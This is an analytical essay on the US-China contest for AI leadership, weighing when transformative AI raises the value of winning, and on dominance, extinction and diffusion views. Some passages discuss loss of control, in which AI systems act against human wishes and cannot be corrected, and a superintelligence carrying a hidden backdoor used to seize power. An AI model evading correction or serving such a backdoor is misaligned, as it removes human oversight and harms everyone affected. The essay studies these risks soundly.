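# What Is at Stake in the Contest for AI Leadership, and Whether Transformative AI Raises the Value of Winning

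## What the contest is about and what winning would mean

The AI leadership contest is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build, use and supply the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments expect AI to drive economic growth and national power, and both have made AI leadership a policy goal. The usual argument for trying to win is that whoever leads will gain lasting economic, military and political power, and that the stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. This argument may be right, but it has several separate parts, and people who agree that their country should win often mean different things by winning.

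### Who competes, and over what

A small number of companies build the models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier. Both governments fund these companies, regulate them and buy from them. The US government also tries to limit China's supply of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI.

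No country makes advanced chips alone. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, Samsung in South Korea supplies memory, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China, and it has pressed its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Those allies therefore matter to the contest regardless of how good their own AI models are.

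Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is itself a competitor, divides the contest into four fronts in its policy paper *2028* (2026). Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models, and domestic adoption is about which countries integrate AI most effectively into their businesses and public services. Global distribution is about whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world economy runs on, and resilience is about which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

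Anthropic ranks intelligence highest because it expects the capability of the best models to drive the largest geopolitical changes and also to win customers. It concedes that a country could lead in intelligence and still fall behind. If China put slightly weaker models to work faster at home and sold them cheaply abroad, the gains might outweigh its disadvantage in intelligence. Anthropic names resilience but sets it aside. Compute matters on every front because both training a model and serving it to millions of users take chips.

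Anthropic has a stake in this contest. It competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants the US government to cut further, and it ranks what it sells first among the four fronts. Readers can use the four fronts without accepting that ranking.

Two of the fronts, domestic adoption and global distribution, are about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first makers to users and rivals. A leading country benefits from its models only if they spread to users, but it is hard to spread them widely without some reaching rivals, which is how the country loses its lead.

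How much the contest matters also depends on how capable AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive task. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AGI could exist for years without being transformative if firms were slow to use it, and a collection of narrower systems could be transformative even if none of them were AGI. Anthropic more or less merges the two ideas by associating transformative AI with a "country of geniuses in a data center".

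### How leadership became official policy

China was early to set a date for leading the world in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Talk of a race became prominent later in the United States. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb programme implies that the prize is a single thing that one side gets first. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which covered domestic innovation, building data centres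 and power supply, and diplomacy. Much of the diplomacy consists of selling allies American chips, models and software as a package, which belongs to the front that Anthropic calls global distribution.

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should drop the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Later that week he hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

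The two governments described the agreement differently. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American text alongside the Chinese State Council's, which refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides differed more in tone. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, while Xi spoke at the White House of keeping its development "always under human control".

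On 29 September Trump signed an order that makes federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI". The full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, changes only the name. SI means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. For now, an American official who speaks of superintelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot, and the claim that America leads in "superintelligence" does not imply that anyone has built AI far beyond human ability.

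The same day, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort, in the words of Trump's post, "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper role of government (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026), so its report should come around the start of February 2027.

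On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran (2026) contrasts this with Xi's speech in Shanghai in July, where he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered developing countries help with open-source models. The offer need not be selfless, since a country that trails at the frontier has good reason to prefer to compete over how widely AI is distributed.

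Some critics doubt that the race existed before people began to talk about it. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and internet users in the United States and China discussed R1, a model that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips with reduced specifications and released in January 2025. American officials took the chips as evidence that export controls leaked, while Chinese state media said they showed the controls had failed. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race.

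That loop seems real, but it doesn't make the rivalry imaginary, since chip controls restrict Chinese companies regardless of how they were first justified. The comparison does cast doubt on the idea that both sides are pursuing the same goal. The Daily Jagran describes American companies as focused on AGI and China as focused on wide adoption, industrial use and open models. If that is roughly accurate, each side could win by its own measure.

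### The value of winning is a difference

American leaders describe the prize in ways that are hard to reconcile. Trump has said that the contest will have one winner, one loser and no second place, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *'AI కాదు- ఇకపై SI'* (2026). Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said after the White House meeting of 29 September that "we can win safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*. Yet in its own paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. The company instead expects a continuing struggle for advantage.

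The debate over AI leadership is fundamentally a disagreement about what happens to the country that comes second. The value of winning is L − F, where L is what a country can expect if it leads and F is what it can expect if a rival leads.

Suppose AI gives the leading country 100 units of benefit and the follower 90. Winning is then worth 10, the difference between them. If AI instead gives the leader 60 and the follower nothing, winning is worth 60, even though the total benefit has fallen from 190 to 60. A country in the first case should care a lot about AI but not much about being first. Penicillin resembled the first case, since most countries had no part in discovering it but their citizens still recovered from infections.

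Trump may well be right that AI is bigger than the Internet, but transformative AI raises the value of winning only if it widens the gap between what the leader and the follower gain, which depends on how the benefits spread. Suppose the leader now gets 100 units of benefit and the follower gets 90, so winning is worth 10. If AI becomes ten times as beneficial and both sides gain in proportion, they get 1,000 and 900, and winning is worth 100. If the better AI also spreads more easily, the follower might get 995, and winning would be worth only 5.

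The word "expect" in the definition matters too, because some outcomes are bad for everybody. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Suppose that in the first example there is a 25% chance of losing control whoever leads, which would leave both countries with nothing. The leader can then expect 75 and the follower 67.5, so winning is worth 7.5, slightly less than before. But if the chance is 25% when one's own country leads and 50% when the rival does, the amounts are 75 and 45, and winning is worth 30. That is three times its value in the first example, though the prize is the same, because the country believes its rival is careless. Part of Anthropic's case for an American lead relies on this reasoning, since it judges Chinese companies' safety practices to be behind those of American ones.

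These sums count only two countries. If two powers lose control of AI, the harm to Brazil or Kenya is what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Neither L nor F includes that harm.

### Three assumptions that divide the views

Which pair of numbers is closest to the truth depends on how powerful AI becomes, whether people can control it, and whether a lead lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts public statements by researchers, executives and forecasters into doctrines according to their views on these questions. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and either dies out or never recovers its position. The replacement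 doctrine is a looser group of views in which AI takes over much human work, possibly nearly all of it, while states and markets survive in recognisable form.

Adherents of the dominance and extinction views both think that superintelligence is possible and may come soon. Most people in the replacement group expect slower progress. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that large language models cannot reach AGI. Amadori and colleagues also place essays by Amodei and by OpenAI's Sam Altman in the replacement group, even though both men foresee rapid automation in them, because they do not foresee an end to the present geopolitical order.

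Those who expect dominance and those who expect extinction both accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to contain it. They disagree about whether humans will keep control, which depends on whether researchers solve the alignment problem, that of making an AI system act in accordance with its operators' goals, before anyone builds such a system. Nobody has a measurement to settle this, and the evidence does little to narrow opinion. The personal estimates that Amadori and colleagues collect for the chance of catastrophe run from 0% (LeCun) through 10–25% (Amodei, who includes deliberate misuse) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger).

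The dominance doctrine depends mainly on the assumption that a lead in AI will last. The argument starts from the point at which AI systems can do most or all of the research that improves AI. The pace of progress then depends on the best available AI rather than on human researchers, and AI also helps with any shortage of chips or energy. The side with the best AI improves faster, so even a small lead keeps growing. This self-reinforcing rise in capability is usually called an intelligence explosion. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and coordinated swarms of drones. On this argument, the leader eventually gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

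RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a version without the weapons, in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's lead until the follower can no longer catch up.

Either chain fails if any one step fails. Rivals may copy or steal each advance, or progress may be held up by slow experiments and factories that smarter software cannot speed up. People in the replacement group expect something like this, so they see a lead in AI as valuable but temporary, like a lead in any other important technology. Under the extinction doctrine, how long a lead lasts hardly matters, because the leader loses control along with everyone else.

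In the earlier calculation, dominance gives about 60 for winning and 0 for losing, so winning is worth nearly everything. Replacement gives closer to 100 and 90, though some of its adherents would make the gap wider. Extinction gives 0 for both, so winning is worth nothing and only not racing is worth a great deal.

Amadori and colleagues caution that it is unclear who inside the winning country would collect the 60 assigned to dominance. Whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to overturn the political and military authorities above them, so a democracy that won the contest could stop being a democracy. An engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system might be able to take power this way.

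The paper's three-way classification has weaknesses. Staff at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote the paper, which ends by calling for international coordination. It puts nearly everyone who expects neither conquest nor catastrophe in a single doctrine, grouping people who foresee full employment with people who foresee almost none. One person can also fit several doctrines. Amodei's statements appear in the discussion of all three, which is consistent with his view that the lead may last, the economy may survive and AI development may go badly wrong.

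Governments can also draw on more than one doctrine, or hold different ones from each other, and Amadori and colleagues think this is dangerous in itself. A state that believes second place means subjugation may take extreme steps to avoid it. A rival that sees only an ordinary competition over technology would have little reason to expect such steps or to negotiate beforehand.

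## The case for winning the contest

Few of the people who think second place would be a disaster set out their whole argument in one place, but they agree on most of it. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will multiply a country's research, economic output and military force.
2. A lead in AI will speed up every other important technology, so the country that is ahead in AI will pull ahead in the rest.
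3. The leader can keep its lead for long enough to use it.
4. A hostile leader would use it against other countries, and probably against its own people.
5. So winning this contest is worth more than winning any earlier contest over technology.

Premises 1 and 2 only raise L, what a country can expect if it leads. If every country got the same AI a month after the leader, both premises could still be true, but F, what a country can expect if a rival leads, would be almost as high as L. Premises 3 and 4 widen the gap between L and F. A lasting lead stops the follower from catching up, and a hostile leader could leave the follower worse off than if nobody had built advanced AI.

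### Research, output and force

To support the claim about power, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) imagines an AI workforce equal to 100 million geniuses. He assigns ten million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence work and general science, which leaves half unassigned. He thinks a country with that workforce could have the same advantage over a rival three years behind that Second World War Marines would have over medieval swordsmen. He does not show how he arrived at three years, so the comparison only illustrates the size of the advantage he expects.

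Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a fuller version of the argument. He expects that once AI systems surpass the best human scientists, their owners will run billions of them day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth more than twenty years of ordinary progress.

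Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much a technological lead of twenty or thirty years matters in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, although an attacker normally wants three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

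The Gulf War is decent evidence that an army with weapons a generation ahead can win easily. It doesn't support the earlier claim of a tenfold speed-up, because the coalition had built its weapons and trained with them long before the war. Automated researchers might produce twenty years' worth of designs in two years and then have to wait for test ranges and factories. Aschenbrenner replies that robots will build and run the factories, so his argument depends on how soon they can do that. If they can, he thinks growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade, while one growing at 3% becomes about a third larger, so a rival that started level would soon have a small fraction of the leader's industry.

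Most technological leads are limited to one technology. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can compensate with strengths elsewhere, and Aschenbrenner accepts this for ordinary weapons. Advanced AI is different if it helps develop every other technology. Anthropic expects it to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a widening lead in all the technologies that matter for national security. Better semiconductors would also improve AI itself.

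The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, because it concerns a model that already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use a system that finds software flaws and chains them together. That seems right, but AI probably speeds up software work the most, because a programmer can test a fix within hours, while testing a new alloy or missile takes much longer.

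### Whether the lead can last

Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound into an advantage in algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI. More chips let a company run more experiments, which turn up more improvements to its algorithms. As AI models take over the research, more chips also give the company more researchers. RAND's model of decisive economic advantage includes a similar feedback loop that runs through the whole economy.

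The gap in compute is large. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of the American-designed chips.

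In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in models at "at least several months" and called even that uncertain. One would expect a much larger lead if compute compounds as described above. Anthropic blames two practices. The first is that Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or rent them in data centres abroad. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the law to remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The second is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs.

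This explanation has the merit of being testable, since the lead should grow if governments close both leaks. If it is right, a lasting lead also depends on enforcement that Anthropic itself says is struggling.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner was less sure that a shortage of chips would hold China back. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to become the tighter limit on the largest data centres, and China builds power stations faster than the United States. According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.

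Aschenbrenner worried most about theft. He thought an engineer could explain the key algorithmic ideas in an hour-long call, and a spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, would have the model itself. So he expected the American lead to survive only if AI companies greatly improved their security.

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins, who worked with him at the White House, also think the lead is vulnerable. They warned in a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs that the American way of developing AI was "reaching its limits", and that those limits could erode or even end American dominance. As a remedy, they proposed a new bargain between the government and the technology companies.

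The people who value an AI lead most also describe it as precarious, yet a lead is worth less the easier it is to lose. The two claims are consistent if theft or smuggling can wipe out the lead only until it passes some threshold, after which it sustains itself. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind when it calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. None of these writers has good evidence that such a threshold exists, or of where it is, and I think this is the weakest part of the argument.

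The case for winning can hold even with a shorter lead if the leader uses it to gain a more lasting advantage before it ends. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, gives an example in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, where he calls the first mover's advantage in AI-driven hacking and defence "significant but perishable". A country that gets the tools first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant hidden access in a rival's systems to deter an attack. Either advantage could outlast the lead, at least until the rival finds the hidden access or a new kind of flaw.

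### What a hostile leader would do

The arguments so far would apply equally if Switzerland were ahead. Being second is dangerous only if the leader would use its advantage to dominate others, and American advocates of winning nearly always have the Chinese Communist Party in mind as that leader.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect AI to make dictatorship worse, for similar reasons. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. Robots and surveillance systems that obeyed a single leader would remove this limit on a dictator's power. Aschenbrenner adds that a dictatorship safe from coups and revolts could last indefinitely.

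That argument is about how a regime treats its own people. As for other countries, Chhabra told the senators that China wants to free itself from foreign technology while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese technology. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone, but he does not want to count on it. A regime could perfect repression at home without trying to subdue anyone abroad, in which case its lead would be terrible for its own citizens but a much smaller loss to everyone else. China's use of AI for surveillance in Xinjiang is better evidence of what it would do at home than abroad.

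The premise doesn't require China to be uniquely bad. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracies because he doesn't know which values are right and trusts systems that can correct their errors. Amodei also worries that AI could help an elected government entrench itself, so he wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop US agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk.

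A Chinese official could also accept every premise and cast the United States as the hostile leader. The historian Harold James, in *人工智能大赌局* (2026, roughly "The Great AI Gamble"), argues that Trump and Xi both treat AI as the key to economic, political and military dominance, and that this has trapped them in zero-sum reasoning. He notes that Xi was already calling AI a "lead goose" in the global technology contest in 2018. If each government believes that the winner will dominate, each has more reason to fear the other's lead and extend its own, so winning becomes more valuable to both even if the technology stays the same.

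### Why faster progress raises the stakes

Being eight months behind matters more when a technology is improving faster. One way to measure AI capability is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months and the follower is T months behind, the leader's models can complete tasks 2^(T/D) times as long as the follower's. The table shows this ratio for three possible doubling times. The last two columns use the shortest and longest leads that Anthropic hopes for.

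| Task length doubles every | 8-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 12 times |
| 4 months | 4 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 6.7 times | 17 times | 295 times |

Suppose the leader's best model can do a task that takes a person 40 hours. The same eight-month lead would limit the follower's best model to tasks of about 18 hours at the slowest of these rates, 10 hours at the middle rate and 6 hours at the fastest.

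However, an army whose AI handles tasks 6.7 times as long as its rival's is not 6.7 times as strong. The ratio can overstate the gap, because a company may be able to split a week's work into pieces that the weaker model can manage. It can also understate the gap, because a small difference in task length could matter a great deal if the leader's model can break into a well-defended network and the follower's can't. The number of chips matters as well, because it limits how many tasks a country can run at once.

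The table also uses the same eight-month delay for the follower at every rate of progress. If better AI helps the follower copy the leader, that delay might fall to four months. Even at the table's fastest rate, the gap would then be only about 2.6 times, little more than at the slowest rate with the full eight months. So faster progress raises the stakes only if imitation doesn't speed up along with it.

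Aschenbrenner's most alarming case is a rapid intelligence explosion. He usually treats a lead of one to three years as decisive, but in this case he thinks a few months could be enough, because they could separate systems of roughly human ability from far superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking, even before being widely deployed.

Speed also leaves the follower less time to respond. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a model's new military abilities within weeks. That is believable for a cyberattack, but less so for anything that requires new equipment or retrained soldiers. ChinaTalk's late 2025 conversation *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* discusses, among other topics, how America could lead at the frontier and still lose a war because the Pentagon was slow to adopt what American companies had built.

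### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper illustrates most of these claims with two scenarios set in 2028, by which time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, American policymakers have closed the leaks. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, the gap is growing, and every company at the frontier is American. Other countries want to work with the United States because it has the best AI, which enlarges the market for American models and gives the democracies more say over the rules. The lead also attracts talented researchers, who extend it further. Washington has more leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI safety and trade.

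In the second story, American policymakers have failed to close the leaks or loosened the chip controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers have gained further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many poorer countries, using older chips and cheap models that are good enough for their customers. This gives Beijing influence over those markets.

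The paper's introduction mentions China overtaking America, but in the second story America still seems to be slightly ahead, as if the situation of May 2026 had continued for two years. Anthropic is therefore comparing a long lead with a short one, while the value of winning, L − F, compares leading with trailing. If a short lead is nearly as bad as the second story suggests, coming first is worth little by itself, and most of the value comes from the size of the lead.

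Anthropic's two stories also leave out many possible outcomes. The United States might close every leak and still see Chinese companies catch up with their own chips, or it might lead by two years and lose control of its own models. In both stories, the outcome depends on American policy, and the good outcome follows from the policies Anthropic recommends: tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI.

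One of the paper's arguments for a long lead applies even if China has no plans to dominate anyone. Anthropic says that when American and Chinese companies are level, each feels more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would relieve some of that pressure.

### Leading in order to go carefully

Some advocates of winning want a lead mainly because it would give them time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks the developers of superhuman AI may need to pause for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute from improving the systems to making them safe. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it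 probably wouldn't pause.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty before it is clear that the United States will win. If a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could gain a great deal by secretly breaking the agreement. Once the outcome is clear, he would have the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. He acknowledges that the period just before the offer is dangerous, because a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to sabotage the leader while it still can.

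Buchanan similarly wants the United States to build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* adds that he thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling the technology. If he is right, China is like the careless rival in the earlier example, which makes an American lead more valuable.

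In *The Bitter Struggle*, a book scheduled for publication on 10 November, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that democracies must not lose the contest but that how they win may matter most of all. They think the hardest conflicts will arise inside democracies, over how much liberty to give up for security and how much caution to give up for speed. They also think democracies are failing to put AI to use. Buchanan wants to stop the technology from concentrating too much power in companies or the state, so he wouldn't count every American lead as a win.

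When he worked in the White House, Buchanan wanted to restrict China's access to chips as tightly as possible. He told ChinaTalk that his view was always "maximalist", though the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had to weigh other concerns. He also said the case for the controls never depended on AGI, since officials could justify them by the chips' use in nuclear weapons design and code-breaking. People can therefore support the controls without accepting the larger argument about transformative AI. ChinaTalk's summary of the conversation is that leadership in compute gives America "time, not safety".

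Using that time for safety is hard because the leader has to know roughly how far ahead it is, and Anthropic describes present estimates as uncertain. The country's lead over its foreign rivals may also be larger than the leading company's lead over its domestic ones. If Anthropic were a year ahead of the best Chinese company but only a month ahead of OpenAI, it would lose its lead at home during a six-month pause unless the other American companies paused too.

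In his policy essay, Amodei proposes giving the government power to block a dangerous model after mandatory outside testing, and in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down together. Measures like these could turn a national lead into time for safety work. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 includes no such pause. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it keeps growing throughout.

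### Leading for its own sake

The Trump administration makes a plainer case. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, quotes Trump telling the General Assembly on 22 September that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan found no official transcript, and news outlets differed on some of the wording, but several carried versions of that line. The line doesn't specify what the winner would gain or how long the victory would last.

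RedState's *Trump* (2026) includes a longer passage from the speech, in which Trump promised to encourage the technology and not "rein it in", while the Justice Department watched for trouble. Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he again called warnings about AI safety a hoax. Someone who believes that has no reason to use a lead to improve safety. A week later he signed the voluntary accord on audits and internal controls, so his policy is less simple than his speech, but he has not offered safety as the reason for leading.

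One way to tell the two positions apart is to ask how large a lead is enough. People who want time for safety work should be able to name a figure, as Aschenbrenner does when he suggests about two years, while those who want dominance for its own sake have no reason to stop at any particular lead. Anthropic's statements fit both positions. Its May paper argues partly from safety and names a range of 12 to 24 months, but in testimony five months earlier, Chhabra asked for "as large of a lead as possible" and offered ways to extend "American dominance in AI".

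Amodei's essay describes a third aim, a coalition of democracies that share chips and defend each other while denying chips to adversaries. He would like the whole world to join eventually. Countries that don't meet the coalition's standards on repression would stay outside, and he wants them to see clearly what they lose by doing so.

Both positions support staying ahead of China, and a Chinese planner looking at American data centres can't tell whether their owners intend to pause later. So even a sincere American promise to use the lead for safety may do little to reassure Beijing.

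### Who gains from the argument

Several of the most vocal advocates of winning have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration telling him that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar argument in 2018, when he told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

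Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, while others want government contracts, lighter regulation or investment returns. People have used the race argument to campaign for export controls and military partnerships, and against regulation. Those policies don't all follow from the argument's premises. For example, if a careless race could end in loss of control, the danger of a Chinese lead is a poor reason to drop safety rules at home.

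Anthropic's commercial stake also shows in Chhabra's testimony. He told the Senate that each part of the contest was critical to keeping American developers of frontier models "dominant", which treats the success of companies like his own as a national interest. But Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, which presumably costs it revenue. It also asks for mandatory testing of its own models, though a large company can afford that more easily than a new competitor can.

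Buchanan and Collins have a different kind of stake, because they helped design the chip controls they now defend. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Chhabra belonged to the same small White House group. Anthropic, Buchanan and Collins all put compute at the centre of the contest, but they are partly repeating a view that the same few people formed together in 2021, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

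A company that sells frontier models has good reason to stress how powerful they will become and how soon the chance to lead will pass, and less reason to ask whether a country could do almost as well by making better use of slightly weaker models. This incentive doesn't make the premises false.

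## The case that adoption matters more than being first

Anthropic concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by putting them to work faster. People who expect this usually see AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves for decades and is used in almost every industry, like electricity. No country won a contest over electricity, but those that wired their factories and homes sooner benefited more. If AI is similar, the contest has no end point at which one country wins everything, and domestic adoption matters most among Anthropic's four fronts.

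### Ding's diffusion theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most detailed historical argument. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay adapted from his book on technology and the rise of great powers, Ding (2024) argues that foundational technologies raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it. Ding rejects the usual account, in which a country pulls ahead by pioneering the most important inventions and dominating the new industries that grow out of them, as Britain did with cotton textiles.

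The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a good test of the two accounts because they predict different winners. Germany had the best claim to lead the new science-based industries. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities trained many of the best chemists. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy.

Ding's explanation centres on machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Much the same tools could make parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American firms used machinery in almost every branch of industry, although it was not the most sophisticated in the world. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as German or British ones.

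According to Ding, a large supply of competent engineers made this possible. States used the proceeds of federal land to found land-grant colleges, which, along with technical institutes, trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. American industry also standardised screw threads and other components, so a small workshop could buy a machine from one supplier and bolts from another. Something similar happened in chemistry, where German companies were ahead in the laboratory, but American universities turned chemical engineering into a common discipline whose graduates could work in oil refining, glass, ceramics or food processing.

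This history shows that a country can trail in important inventions and still come out ahead. It is weaker evidence that engineering education was the cause. The United States also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and expensive labour, all of which gave factory owners reasons to install machines. Ding claims less than some of his admirers do. In a podcast interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said his book doesn't try to explain everything about Britain's rise, only how technology contributed if it was the driving force. His theory also concerns productivity over decades, so we can learn little from it about a weapon that could decide a war in weeks.

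In 2024, Ding thought the United States was well placed because American businesses had adopted cloud computing and industrial software much sooner than Chinese ones. He wanted Washington to put more effort into community colleges and centres that help small manufacturers test new equipment. He doubted that attempts to cut China off from AI would work, since no country had managed to monopolise the foundational technologies of earlier revolutions.

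### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the way organisations adopt software. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

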